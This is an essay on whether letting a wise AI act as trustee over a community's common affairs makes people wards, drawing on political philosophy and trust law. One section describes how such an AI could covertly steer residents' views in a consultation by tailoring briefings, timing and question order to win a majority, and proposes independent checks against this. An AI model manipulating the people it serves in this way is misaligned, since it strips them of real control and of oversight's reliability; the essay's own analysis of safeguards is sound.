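The point about digital minds matters if such minds can suffer, but it mainly supports giving them votes. That is different from letting a few wise AIs decide for everyone, because a people with digital citizens could still govern itself. The comparison with representatives is weak because voters can remove representatives. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this, and would like an early hand-off to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people should keep such a power or "tie ourselves to the mast". If people really could take back control, they would have the final say and the objection would lose most of its force. But they would then have something close to the amateur's veto, so the chess argument,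 if sound, would count against this safeguard too.

Some readers of the essay raised practical problems. One thought that whoever controlled the AIs' training could capture every institution at once, and that the AIs' virtue would be no protection if someone could rewrite it. Another objection was that a legal way to take back control would be useless once the AIs ran the infrastructure. A more sympathetic reader pointed out that most people already have very little control over society's biggest questions, and might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent ruler.

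Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* has a more limited goal. The AIs would deal with the risks of powerful AI systems, while people kept control of longer-run decisions that depend heavily on values, such as how to govern the Earth. This proposal works only if the two kinds of decision can be separated.

### Who can tell that the AI is right

The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that anyone could separate them cleanly. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he examined "guardianship", or rule by a minority specially qualified to govern, which he regarded as democracy's most serious rival. Guardians would need to know what is good, be disposed to pursue it, and have the technical knowledge to bring it about.

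Some of Dahl's doubts depend on human limits. Few people have all three qualities, power tends to corrupt those who do, and nobody can master more than a few of the fields that a government deals with. An AI might not have these limits. One system could be an expert in both cardiology and building costs, and it would have no children to favour. But it could have faults that no human ruler has, and we could learn little about those from Dahl's evidence about kings and party officials.

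His other arguments apply to any guardian. One is that technical knowledge cannot settle how much risk to accept or how to trade one good against another. Suppose the 300 healthy years are an average, and the research hospital has an even chance of adding 600 years or none, while the clinic will certainly add 100. The sixty could then reasonably prefer the clinic even if the AI were right about every probability. Without the risk, adding up healthy years would still assume that a year is worth the same to a child as to a ninety-year-old. Arneson's climbers don't have this difficulty, because they all want to get down alive.

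Dahl also distinguished delegating decisions from giving up final control over them. Patients usually follow their doctor's advice, but they choose the doctor and can leave. This argument still works when the AI is right about everything, as in the original version of the example. It shows that the sixty can accept expert guidance without having a trustee they cannot remove, though not that they will take the advice.

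Bentham's Bulldog could reply to the argument about trade-offs that questions of value also have right answers, and that AIs may find them. A follow-up, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, estimates a chance of perhaps 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. It adds that even AIs that fell short would probably be closer to the right answers than people are.

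It would still be hard to know when this had happened. An amateur can tell that Carlsen is the better chess player because he wins. Moral philosophy has no such result, so an AI with unusual conclusions could be either wiser than its examiners or wrong. The essay suggests surveying philosophers and designing benchmarks. On the podcast, Moorhouse was sceptical of schemes in which AIs help evaluate one another's philosophy. Arneson reports the same problem for rule by the most competent citizens, since nobody has a neutral test for competence about justice. The people certifying the AI would have to rely on the same human judgment that the hand-off was meant to replace. They might be able to certify its health forecasts, which can eventually be checked against outcomes, but I would not expect comparable evidence about how to weigh the interests of the old against those of the young.

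### From being right to being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he calls it a fallacy to infer that they should be in charge. A neighbour may be right about your diet without being entitled to choose your lunch. As Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Estlund calls a state legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and says it has authority if its commands can create duties. Superior knowledge does not establish legitimacy or authority without a further premise.

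Estlund thinks the further premise will fail. He thinks a justification of political power must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. In the fund example, the AI's knowledge gives the sixty an excellent reason to vote for the hospital, but it does not entitle the AI to overrule them if they vote for the clinic. He also thinks democratic procedures must tend to produce better decisions than chance would, since otherwise a coin toss would be just as fair.

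If an AI had a forty-year public record, reasonable people probably wouldn't dispute its skill at forecasting healthy years, any more than they now dispute that calculators are good at long division. They probably would still disagree about whether it was good at judging how to weigh those years. Estlund's argument is therefore weaker when the AI's advantage is purely technical. Raz and Arneson also do not commit the fallacy he describes, because each adds a premise, Raz about helping people act on their reasons and Arneson about results. Estlund's readers have to decide whether those premises are true.

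Several critics think Raz's premise leaves out something about democracy. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* rejects the normal justification thesis as a test of whether a democracy is legitimate. Marmor argues in *Authority Equality and Democracy* that legitimacy depends partly on fairness, which in politics requires an equal distribution of power. Marmor's argument would explain why the forty should accept the clinic after losing a fair vote, even though the hospital would have served them better, but it explains less well why the children should accept it.

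Immanuel Kant thought that nobody may impose his own idea of happiness on others. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, he called a paternal government the worst despotism imaginable, because it treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them and must wait for the ruler to decide how they should be happy. Good results would not excuse such a government, since Kant objected to the ruler's reason for ruling.

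Kant only partly supports the sixty. He allowed a state to promote prosperity to keep itself secure, and his test of a just law was whether a people could have agreed to it. The residents could certainly have agreed to a hospital that nobody has to use. He also denied the vote to women and servants. His argument does count against a charter that justifies the AI's power by its knowledge of what will make people happy. This supports the charge that people under a trustee are wards, but it doesn't establish that a majority should choose the building.

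### What people lose when someone else decides well

In Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the good despot is a ruler with extraordinary abilities who supervises the whole of public life. Mill doubted that anyone with those abilities would accept such an exhausting job, except as a temporary escape from something worse. But if one did, he wrote, the result would be one superhuman mind "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". An AI would not find the job exhausting, so it fits the hypothetical better than any king.

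Mill thought the passivity followed from absolute power itself. Few people take the trouble to think hard about a question when their conclusions will have no effect, and people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. On this view the residents would get their 300 healthy years and gradually lose both the ability and the wish to decide anything together. (Mill made an exception for peoples he considered uncivilised, for whom he thought despotism could be legitimate, and colonial governments made similar claims.)

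This prediction seems too strong for people who still have other things to do. Residents who never discuss the fund might still run businesses, raise children, do research and argue about football. Kant published the *Critique of Pure Reason* under Frederick the Great, an absolute monarch, and was hardly mentally passive. But his freedom depended on who was king. In 1794, under Frederick's successor, the government reprimanded him for his writings on religion.

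Mill also considered a milder despot, one who permits a free press, leaves local business to local people and listens to an elected council. He agreed that this would remove much of the harm, but thought it would also produce a public with opinions of its own, which would sometimes oppose the ruler. A ruler who gave way would no longer be a despot, and one who refused would have to suppress the opposition or live with growing hostility. An active population would presumably put an AI trustee in the same position eventually. Mill may have underrated the possibility that people would keep arguing but accept losing. The losing side in an election usually does, though people might be less patient if they could never win.

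There is little direct evidence on whether political participation has the benefits Mill hoped for. Arneson mentions the political philosopher Jason Brennan's view that studies of actual democracies have not confirmed those hopes. Arneson adds that the relevant comparison is with whatever would replace democracy, which nobody has observed.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes a similar prediction about AI. Krook assumes an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and is much more intelligent than people. People would then have to choose between following its recommendations and deciding for themselves, with worse results. The more often they followed it, the less able they would become to do anything else. Krook compares this to placing the entire human race under a conservatorship, the American arrangement in which a court appoints someone to manage an adult's affairs.

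Two of the studies he cites bear on Mill's claim. Microsoft researchers surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and their effort shifted towards checking and combining what it produced. Kunst used wage and employment data from more than 160 countries and found that technological change since the 1950s had greatly reduced the number of skilled craft jobs in manufacturing, which left workers without the jobs where they would have learned the craft.

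The survey relies on what people said about themselves, so it cannot show that they permanently lost any ability. Kunst's finding may be more worrying for self-rule, because people mostly learn to run public affairs by serving on committees and councils. If an AI took over those posts, the next generation would have nowhere to learn. Both studies suggest that people lose the particular skills they stop using, which is a narrower and more believable claim than Mill's.

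Krook's main example of a conservatorship is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money and much of her life from 2008 to 2021. She kept touring and performing throughout. Her case shows that someone can stay very active in other areas, keep her abilities, and still object strongly to having no control. It is a poor model of a trustee who really knows best, however, because many people disputed that the arrangement served her interests.

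Krook goes further and claims that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. That can't be true of every loss, because people sensibly give up some control over their savings to a pension trustee. To defend the claim, he discusses American slave owners who said their slaves were happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, on how slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's remark is good evidence that people with power over others misjudge how they feel, which is a reason to be wary of a trustee's reports of its own success. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. But slavery would have been wrong even if the slaves had been happy, and his conclusion makes the objection depend on happiness, which a good trustee might be able to provide.

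Whether people would keep other fields of activity depends on what else AI takes over. Krook expects it to replace people in work, creative life and care as well as in government. If it does, Mill's prediction would be much more plausible than it was for a king. An AI that ran only the fund would leave people nearly all their other activities. It could also leave the adults one decision in ten for practice. If they chose the equivalent of the clinic each time, ten years of decisions would yield 2,800 healthy years instead of 3,000, a loss that might be worth accepting to maintain the skill. But the trustee would still decide how much practice the adults got.

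## Whether a duty to consult beneficiaries answers the objection

A charter could oblige the AI to ask its adult beneficiaries what they want before it decides. Defenders of the trusteeship could then say that these adults take part in the decision. Whether that is true depends on what the duty requires, because people use "consultation" to mean several different things.

Suppose the AI plans to build the hospital. An adult resident might only be told of the plan. She might also be able to tell the AI what she thinks of it, or receive its reasons for going ahead. If she and her neighbours had a veto, they could stop the hospital but could not order a clinic in its place. They would make the decision themselves only if the AI had to build what they chose.

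A person can be given facts, a hearing, reasons or a veto without being given all four. In *Londonderry*, Lady Helen Walsh got facts and a hearing but no reasons, while the appointors had a veto because the trustees needed their consent.

### What trustees must tell beneficiaries

The Uniform Trust Code is a model statute from 2000 that 36 American states and other jurisdictions had adopted in some version by 2022. Section 813 requires a trustee to keep "qualified" beneficiaries, roughly those who can receive money now or are next in line, reasonably informed about how the trust is running, and to tell them the "material facts necessary for them to protect their interests". The trustee must also send a yearly report of the property, debts, income and spending, including the trustee's own pay, and give a copy of the trust document to any beneficiary who asks. Vermont Statutes Online's *Duty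 to inform and report* contains these duties in almost the same words.

The official comments, which the Kansas Judicial Council printed with its own notes, add that a trustee may have to warn the beneficiaries before selling land, a family business or anything else that is hard to value or replace, so that they can protect themselves. The trustee may stay silent if disclosure would seriously harm them, for example by driving away the only serious buyer. If the same rule covered large building projects, the sixty would have time to argue or sue before work on the hospital began. But section 813 does not require a trustee to take any notice of what beneficiaries say.

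In some places the person who creates the trust, called the settlor, can remove even this protection. Under the Utah Code's *Duty to inform and report*, in force since May 2025, a trustee must keep beneficiaries informed except to the extent that the terms of the trust provide otherwise. David English, who led the drafting of the Uniform Trust Code, says in the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25* that the most controversial question was how far a settlor could limit disclosure, and that the Uniform Trust Code's rule "really hasn't satisfied anyone".

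### A trustee who did not ask

Some trustees must also find out about their beneficiaries. The leading example is the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Marsman v. Nasca* (1991). Sara Marsman died in 1971 and left about $65,600 in trust for her husband, known as Cappy. The trustee was James Farr, the lawyer who had drafted her will. He had to pay Cappy the income, and could also pay out capital for Cappy's "comfortable support and maintenance", in his "sole and uncontrolled discretion", after considering what other support Cappy had. Whatever remained when Cappy died would go to a trust for Sara's daughter Sally and her family.

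Cappy lost his job as a riding instructor in 1972, and his income the next year was $3,441. In February 1974 he told Farr that he needed money. Farr sent $300 and asked him to explain in writing why he needed support. Cappy never did, and Farr made no enquiries for the next nine years. Later in 1974, after several of his cheques bounced, Cappy signed his house over to Sally and her husband, using a deed that Farr drew up. In return, he could live there for life, and they would pay the mortgage, taxes, insurance and major repairs. When Cappy died in 1987, the trust still held more than $80,000. Sally's widower then told Cappy's second wife, Margaret, to leave the house.

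The court held that Farr had a duty to inquire into Cappy's needs, despite his "uncontrolled" discretion, and had failed to do so. It told the lower court to work out how much capital would have let Cappy keep the house, and to have that sum paid to his estate. Margaret did not get the house, because Sally and her husband had given value for it and knew of no breach of trust. Farr did not have to pay anything himself, because the will exempted him from liability for anything short of "willful neglect or default".

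The duty has some substance. The court relied on an earlier case in which the judges found it inadequate for a trustee to send beneficiaries a questionnaire about their needs without following up on incomplete answers. But the duty is to ask about needs, and the terms of the will determine which needs count. The court read "comfortable support" as the standard of living that was normal for Cappy before the trust began. If Cappy had said he would rather give the capital to Margaret, Farr would probably have had no power to give it to her.

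### When the sixty prevail

An English rule about land comes much closer to letting beneficiaries decide. Section 11 of the *Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996* requires trustees of land to consult, "so far as practicable", the adult beneficiaries who have a present right to enjoy the land. The trustees must then give effect to those beneficiaries' wishes "so far as consistent with the general interest of the trust". If the beneficiaries disagree, the trustees must follow the majority, measured by the value of their interests.

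The settlor can exclude all of this in the terms of the trust. The section also does not apply to trusts under wills made before the Act came into force. It applies to other trusts created before then only if the people who created them, or the survivors who still have legal capacity, opt in by an irrevocable deed.

The AI's charter could apply section 11 to the fund, but under the current terms a literal copy would not require the AI to consult anyone. The terms require the AI to spend the yield for the benefit of all 120 people and give nobody a share of their own. In English law, someone who merely might benefit from a trustee's discretion has no present right to the property, and section 11 requires consultation only with beneficiaries who have such a right.

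Suppose instead that each of the 120 people has an equal share. The AI must consult the 100 adults, and the children's shares do not count towards either side. The adults who want the clinic hold 60 of the 100 shares that count, so the AI must build it unless doing so would conflict with the general interest of the trust.

The result can change if the shares are unequal. If each of the forty held two shares and each of the sixty held one, the forty would outvote the sixty by 80 shares to 60, and the AI would have to build the hospital. Counting by value makes sense when people have put different sums into a house, but in the common affairs of a people it would give the rich more votes.

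Even with equal shares, much depends on the phrase "general interest of the trust", which section 11 does not define. On a narrow reading, the AI could refuse only wishes that would damage the trust, such as selling its assets for a fraction of their value. A clinic that adds 100 healthy years is a reasonable use of the money, so the sixty would prevail. On a broad reading, the general interest is whatever does the most good for all the beneficiaries. The AI believes the hospital would add another 200 healthy years, about 33 of them for the children, whom nobody consulted, so it could build the hospital and still comply with the section. The majority would prevail only when the AI agreed with it or had no strong view.

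A charter meant to let the sixty win would need to adopt the narrow reading explicitly, and preferably let someone other than the AI apply it. The words "so far as practicable" would cause less trouble. Human trustees may struggle to reach scattered beneficiaries, but an AI could ask a hundred people in a minute. It might still have a good excuse for not consulting the residents in an emergency, or when it was making thousands of small decisions a day, too many for them to keep up with.

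### Seats among the trustees

Beneficiaries can also join the body that decides. Under the British *Pensions Act 2004*, members must nominate at least a third of the trustees of most trust-based workplace pension schemes. Everyone still building up a pension or already drawing one must be able to take part in the nominations, directly or through an organisation that represents them. Former employees who have not yet retired have no such guarantee. Member-nominated trustees have the same functions as the other trustees, and removing one requires the agreement of all the others. The proportion can exceed a third only with the employer's approval, although the government can raise the minimum to a half by order.

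A seat on the board gives members more than consultation does, because they hear the reasons for the trustees' decisions. Lady Helen would have learned a great deal by sitting in their meetings. Serving also gives some members practice in running things, which partly answers the complaint that people under a trustee lose the ability to decide.

But member-nominated trustees owe their duties to all the beneficiaries, and the members who chose them cannot give them orders. The other trustees can also outvote them. Suppose a board ran the fund by majority vote, with the AI casting six votes and elected residents casting three. The sixty could elect all three residents, and the AI could still outvote them and build a hospital.

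Member seats on pension trustee boards seem hardest to keep in large schemes with professional trustees. The Pensions Regulator's *Arrangements for member-nominated trustee appointments* lists schemes whose trustees are all independent among those exempt from the requirement to have member-nominated trustees. According to WTW's *Raising standards in trusteeship governance and administration* (2025), the government accepts that merging schemes into fewer, larger ones creates challenges for member-nominated trusteeship. Burges Salmon's *DWP's trusteeship consultation* reports that ministers asked how boards take account of members' views, a question that arises especially where professionals or companies are in charge. In March 2026, the Trades Union Congress asked for minimum requirements for member representation, according to Professional Pensions' *TUC calls for workers to have more say*.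 An AI trustee of common affairs would be very large and very expert, so it would face the same pressure to drop member seats.

The table shows what each arrangement ordinarily gives beneficiaries. The last row is for a trust whose terms require the trustee to get the beneficiaries' consent.

| | Facts | A hearing | Reasons | A veto | The decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform (section 813) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
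| Duty of inquiry (*Marsman*) | No | Yes, about needs | No | No | No |
| Duty to consult about land (section 11) | Not expressly | Yes, for adults with a present share | No | No | Sometimes, for the majority by value |
| Member-nominated trustees | For those on the board | Through those on the board | For those on the board | No | A minority share of the votes |
| Consent requirement | Usually | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

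A veto is stronger than it first appears. If a majority of the adults can block any project and the sixty reject the hospital, the AI must propose something else or leave the 1,000 units unspent. Since 100 healthy years are better than none, a trustee that cared about its beneficiaries should propose the clinic. But the AI still chooses what to propose. It could offer a smaller hospital and let the sixty decide whether to hold out for another year.

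The official comments quoted by the Kansas Judicial Council also require the trustee to take appropriate action if a refusal of consent would result in a serious breach of trust. This might mean asking a court to overrule the sixty. The comments distinguish a veto from a power to direct, which lets someone other than the trustee initiate a decision that the trustee normally carries out.

### Whether serving people means talking with them

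Ethan Leib and David Ponet, who write about government as a fiduciary relationship, make a more ambitious case for consultation. As Jackson summarises it, they argue that trustees cannot act in people's best interests without deliberating with them and actively seeking their views on what would serve them best. On this view, consultation is a necessary part of the trustee's job.

This reply clearly has some merit, because what is good for people depends partly on what they care about, and they often know more about that than anyone else. Farr could not tell whether Cappy was comfortable without asking him. The AI may know how many healthy years each building would add and still not know how much the sixty value being treated by a nurse who knows them.

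Leib and Ponet made the argument in a 2012 article, *Fiduciary Representation and Deliberative Engagement with Children*. A small child cannot vote, sign a contract or give a trustee binding orders. If a trustee must still talk seriously with the child, the duty to consult cannot depend on the beneficiary having authority over the decision. It would therefore cover the 20 children in the fund, whom section 11 leaves out, and it applies at least as strongly to the adults.

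For the same reason, the argument does not answer the complaint about control. Good parents who are thinking of moving house will ask their six-year-old about it, take the answer seriously and perhaps change their plans, but the parents still decide. If the AI treated the hundred adults this way, it would show them respect and probably make better decisions. But the adults would have the standing of well-treated children, which is what people object to when they say that a trustee makes people wards.

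A supporter of Leib and Ponet could reply that real deliberation constrains a trustee much more than a hearing does, because the AI would have to answer objections and be ready to change its mind. It could not wait to consult people until it had begun to carry out its plan. But the AI would also be better at debating than the people it consulted, and it would judge who had won.

It is also unclear who would enforce such a duty. A court could check that the AI held a meeting, but would find it much harder to check that the AI listened. In *Translating Fiduciary Principles Into Public Law* (2013), Leib, Ponet and Michael Serota doubt that judges are usually the best people to enforce public officials' fiduciary duties, and point out that elections, newspapers, watchdog groups and civil society also help enforce them. Those checks are reassuring for a legislator who must face the voters, but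 an AI trustee that never stood for election would escape one of them.

Leib and Ponet's argument conflicts with Jackson's view that private trustees ask beneficiaries what they need only to serve the settlor's purposes. She cites *Marsman* as an example and describes the answers as "collected as data". The Kansas Judicial Council's text supports her. Under the official comments, a court considering whether to remove a trustee is to look at the beneficiaries' interests as the terms of the trust provide them, "not as defined by the beneficiaries".

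The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Jackson cites her own earlier article on public administration as agreeing with Leib and Ponet, so her point seems to be about trusts that serve a private settlor's wishes. If a company wrote the AI's charter, her description would fit well, and the AI would consult the residents in order to carry out the company's purposes. If the residents wrote the charter, they would be the settlors too, so their views would also be evidence of the settlors' wishes, and the AI would have a stronger reason to follow them. That reason would weaken as the residents who wrote the charter died.

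### A trustee that already knows the answer

If people's views are only data, a trustee doesn't need to ask for views it can already predict. Jackson considers a system in which algorithms assign each citizen to a proxy who votes on behalf of people with exactly matching preferences, and who makes an educated guess when instructions are unclear. Seventeenth-century Maryland tried something similar without software. Freemen sent proxies to the assembly, but so often revoked them, switched to others or turned up in person that counting the votes became almost impossible, though software could handle that task.

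Suppose the AI predicts each adult's choice between the clinic and the hospital correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would almost never misidentify the majority if people were split 60 to 40, but it would do so about one time in four if they were split 51 to 49. It could therefore consult people only when opinion was closely divided, and a more accurate AI would rarely need to consult them at all.

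Jackson expects this kind of system to appeal to people who think of democracy as adding up preferences. Deliberative democrats would object that preferences ought to change when people hear better arguments. That objection is weaker against an AI that could also predict what the residents would think after a month of discussion. But because the discussion would not have happened, the sixty would not have learned why the forty wanted a hospital, and none of the residents would have practised arguing about it.

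Predicting people's preferences also gives them less to check than a public vote does. After a vote, everyone can compare the result with what the AI does. If the AI instead announces that 60 of the adults would prefer the clinic, each resident can confirm only their own part of the forecast. If it announces nothing, residents can't tell whether it predicted their preferences wrongly or broke its promise to follow them.

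A binding vote also settles the matter, which no forecast can do. Even when polls make an election result nearly certain, the country still holds the election, because the votes give the winner the office. So accurate prediction weakens a right to be heard far more than it weakens a right to decide. As the AI got better at predicting the adults' views, it would learn less from hearing them, but their power to order the clinic would matter as much as before.

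Prediction is still useful. Few people want to vote on every bus timetable, and an AI that guessed well would save them a lot of trouble. The residents might reasonably let it act on its guesses about small matters, provided they could see each guess and make binding corrections.

### A trustee that can change the answer

An AI that can predict how people will answer a question can usually influence their answers too. It can predict how each resident would react to several versions of the briefing and send the one most likely to produce the answer it wants. If it runs the consultation, it also chooses the timing, the options and the order of the questions. Only eleven of the sixty would have to change sides to give the hospital a majority of 51 to 49.

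Some of this influence would be welcome. If the AI explains its health forecasts honestly and eleven people change their minds, the consultation has worked. But the same skill could win a majority for a worse project, or persuade people that they don't much mind who decides.

Asking the residents afterwards whether they were satisfied would not help much either. Cappy thought Farr was "great", according to Margaret, and he had approved the trust's accounts. The Massachusetts Appeals Court gave the approval no weight, because Cappy did not know that the trust's capital could pay for his house. The judges could read the will to identify what he did not know. But if an AI had steered the residents by emphasis and timing alone, everything it told them might be true, and a court might find no missing fact.

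Making a consultation binding gives the trustee more reason to influence what people say. A trustee that only has to listen gains little by changing their views, since it can build the hospital anyway. Under the narrow reading of section 11, the AI could build the hospital only if the majority supported it, so an AI convinced that the hospital was better would have a strong reason to try to change the majority's view. The residents could make this easier to detect by recording their views before the AI spoke to them, publishing the counts from before and after, and having an equally capable advocate argue for the clinic. An AI could not credibly run those checks on itself, so the charter would have to assign them to someone else.

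## Trusts for competent adults, and the power to instruct, replace or end

A duty to consult leaves the decision with the trustee, but many trusts let someone else overrule the trustee, dismiss it or take the property back. Rich, capable people often put their own money into such trusts, and nobody regards them as wards. A defender of AI trusteeship can therefore say that the objection applies only to a badly drafted charter, and that a better one would give the residents these powers. The devices trust lawyers use to grant such powers work well for one person or a small family, but less well for a group that disagrees.

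### Trustees who take orders

In a bare trust, the trustee holds the property and does what the beneficiary says with it. Stockbrokers often hold customers' shares this way, through a company that is named on the share register but has no say over when to sell. Premise 1, that beneficiaries cannot direct the trustee, is false of a bare trust. But a bare trustee has almost nothing to decide. If the AI held the fund on these terms, the residents would get no benefit from its judgment unless they asked for its advice. Somebody would also have to work out what the AI's instructions were when a hundred residents disagreed.

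A revocable trust leaves the settlor in charge. Americans use it mainly in place of a will. The settlor puts property into the trust, lives off it, and names the people who will receive the rest after the settlor dies. Section 603 of the Uniform Trust Code, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprints, provides that as long as the settlor can revoke the trust, the trustee owes its duties "exclusively" to the settlor, and everyone else's rights are subject to the settlor's control. Utah's version, *Settlor's powers* (Utah Legislature, 2025), also allows the trustee to follow a direction from the settlor that contradicts the trust's terms.

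Suppose the hundred adults had each contributed a hundredth of the fund and kept the power to revoke. Under the Code's ordinary rule for trusts with several settlors, each could revoke or amend the trust only for the part they contributed. The sixty could take out enough to produce 600 units a year, leaving the forty with 400. If each building costs the full 1,000, neither side could build anything. The 20 children would be even worse off because they contributed nothing. While the adults could revoke, the AI would owe its duties only to the adults and would no longer have to weigh the children's interests.

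Control of this kind also normally ends when the settlor dies. If the power to revoke belonged only to the original contributors, people born later would eventually inherit a trust that nobody could revoke. To last, the power would have to belong to whichever adults were on the electoral roll at any given time.

In a directed trust, the terms give someone other than the trustee power over part of the trustee's work. This person is called a trust director, protector or adviser. The Colorado Bar Association's *Proposed Additions to Conforming Changes for UDTA* (2018) includes the official comments on the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 American model statute. They explain that a director may have power over investments or payments, or even power to amend the terms. In Utah, according to Justia's *Duty and liability of directed trustee* (2025), the trustee must take reasonable action to carry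 out the director's decision unless doing so would be wilful misconduct. Delaware defines wilful misconduct as intentional wrongdoing, so even gross negligence does not qualify. Under such a rule, an AI could not refuse to build the clinic merely because it thought the clinic was a poor choice.

A charter might make the adults, voting by majority, the director of the fund. The sixty could then order the clinic. But under the model Act, as the Maine Legislature summarises it, a director has the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. The Act exempts a beneficiary's power over their own interest, but a vote on the fund would affect everybody's. A judge could therefore review how the residents had instructed the AI, and the sixty might have to show that they had voted with loyalty and care towards the children. A resident who chose the clinic because it would be near their house could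 be in breach of trust, though voters in an ordinary election owe no such duty.

If the director were instead a committee of experts, or the human protectors Reyes wants to appoint alongside AI trustees, the people would have control only if they could choose or instruct that committee or those protectors.

### Ending a trust in England and in Massachusetts

The English rule in *Saunders v Vautier* may allow beneficiaries to end a trust even if the settlor never mentioned that power. In the original case, it freed a young heir from waiting until he was 25 for his inheritance. Later courts applied the rule to groups of beneficiaries, who can end a trust and divide the property as they like if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to all of the property, and all agree.

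Beneficiaries cannot keep the trust going and run it themselves, as *Brockbank* shows. Those who wanted a different trustee might therefore have had to end the trust, take the property and set up a new trust.

Section 19 of the 1996 Act now lets beneficiaries who meet the *Saunders* conditions replace a trustee by written direction. They must all name the same person, and any of them can withdraw in writing until the trustee has complied. The settlor can exclude the section, and it does not apply if the trust document names somebody to choose new trustees. If a developer named itself in the charter to choose the AI's successor, the residents therefore could not use section 19.

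American courts took a different view of inheritances like the one in *Saunders*. Wilbur Claflin of Massachusetts left a third of a fund in trust for his son Adelbert, who was to receive $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the rest before he turned 25. Nobody else had any interest in the money, so he would have won in England.

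Adelbert lost in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889). Justice Field reasoned that people may give away their property with whatever restrictions they like, unless the law or public policy forbids it. He also thought the restriction had some use, because Adelbert was less likely to squander money he did not yet have. Adelbert could still sell his interest, and his creditors could take it. An English judge would have seen this as a reason to give him the property at once. Field thought it irrelevant, because the restrictions a father had imposed were valid even if he could have imposed more.

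Section 411 of the Uniform Trust Code largely keeps the *Claflin* rule, although states have enacted different versions, according to the ACTEC Foundation. If the settlor and all the beneficiaries consent, they can end an irrevocable trust whatever its purpose. If the settlor is dead or refuses, all the beneficiaries must consent and satisfy a court that the trust is no longer needed for any "material purpose". Under the official comments, courts should not infer such a purpose too readily, and the usual proof is evidence that the settlor was concerned about a beneficiary's "management skills, judgment, or level of maturity". According to Sitkoff, courts have had little difficulty finding a material purpose.

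This rule is a problem for the claim that people under an AI trustee would not be wards. Under section 411, a settlor's doubts about the beneficiaries' judgment are a reason to stop them from ending the trust. A charter that gave the AI power because people decide badly would therefore state a material purpose, and the residents could not end the arrangement even if all of them wanted to.

Sitkoff defends *Claflin* by arguing that beneficiaries as a class gain from it. If settlors could not rely on their restrictions, they might make fewer gifts, and Adelbert's father might have left the money to someone else. This argument seems reasonable for gifts, but it is much weaker when the property is a town's own revenue, because the residents do not need to persuade anybody to give it to them. A developer might offer the AI only on terms that nobody could later undo, and the residents would then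 have to decide whether the AI's help was worth accepting those terms.

American beneficiaries also have a harder time removing a trustee. Traditionally, courts would remove one for dishonesty or a serious breach of trust but not over a simple disagreement, and they were even more reluctant to remove someone the settlor had chosen. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a unanimous request from the beneficiaries counts in favour of removal, but the court must also find that removal serves their interests and is consistent with the trust's material purposes, and that a suitable successor is available.

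Premise 1 is therefore truer of American law than of English law. In both countries, beneficiaries ordinarily cannot tell a trustee how to use a discretion. But in England, capable adults who are together entitled to all the trust property can end the trust if they all agree, whereas an American settlor can prevent this. English settlors cannot choose the stricter rule, which Sitkoff considers a serious flaw in English law, though someone worried about self-rule would probably count it as an advantage.

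### One holdout and twenty children

Beneficiaries can use *Saunders* only if together they are entitled to the whole fund, so suppose the charter leaves the fund only to the 120 people now alive. The sixty still cannot end the trust. Ninety-nine of the hundred adults could not end it either, because a single refusal blocks it. If each adult were 99% likely to agree and decided independently, all hundred would agree only about 37% of the time. In a town of a thousand adults, all thousand would agree about once in 23,000 attempts.

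The person who refuses might trust the AI, dislike the neighbours or want to be paid for agreeing. Whatever the reason, the AI stays in office, and the other ninety-nine people live under an arrangement that one person prefers.

American law deals with holdouts better. If all the beneficiaries could have ended the trust by agreeing, section 411 lets a court approve the change without unanimity, as long as it adequately protects anyone who did not consent. According to the official comments, the court might continue part of the trust for the objector, buy them an annuity, or pay them the value of their interest. These solutions work for money, but they would not work for a resident who wants the AI to go on deciding which buildings the town needs, because the AI cannot decide that for her while everyone else decides it by vote.

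Even if all 100 adults agree, the 20 children are too young to consent, and their parents cannot use *Saunders* on their behalf. The residents could wait until the youngest child turned 18, but if new babies also became beneficiaries, each birth would restart the wait.

Humanity could never use the rule that gives a single heir complete control of an inheritance. About 130 million people are born every year, so some living beneficiaries will always be children. If the trust is also for people who do not exist yet, the living are never entitled to the whole of it and do not meet the rule's conditions even in principle.

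### A court that consents for the children

For families in this position, the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* lets the English High Court approve changing or revoking a trust on behalf of children, unborn people, adults who lack capacity and some people who may become entitled later. With one narrow exception, the court may do so only if the arrangement would benefit the person it is consenting for. Law Journals' *Swan & ors v Gibbs & ors* (2020) reports the court's explanation that it supplies the consent these beneficiaries cannot give. The Act does not let the court consent for a capable adult who refuses.

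Judges routinely consent on behalf of future people. In one High Court judgment published by The National Archives, the judge approved changes to family settlements on behalf of several children and everyone not yet born who might benefit.

Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* explains that the settlor's wishes matter in these cases only so far as they concern the interest of the person for whom the court is consenting. In *Goulding v James* (1997), a woman had left property so that her daughter would receive only the income and her grandson would receive the capital only if he reached 40. They proposed to take 45% each at once and leave 10% for any great-grandchildren, whose chance of inheriting under the will was worth less than 2%. The Court of Appeal approved the proposal, even though the woman had tried to prevent this.

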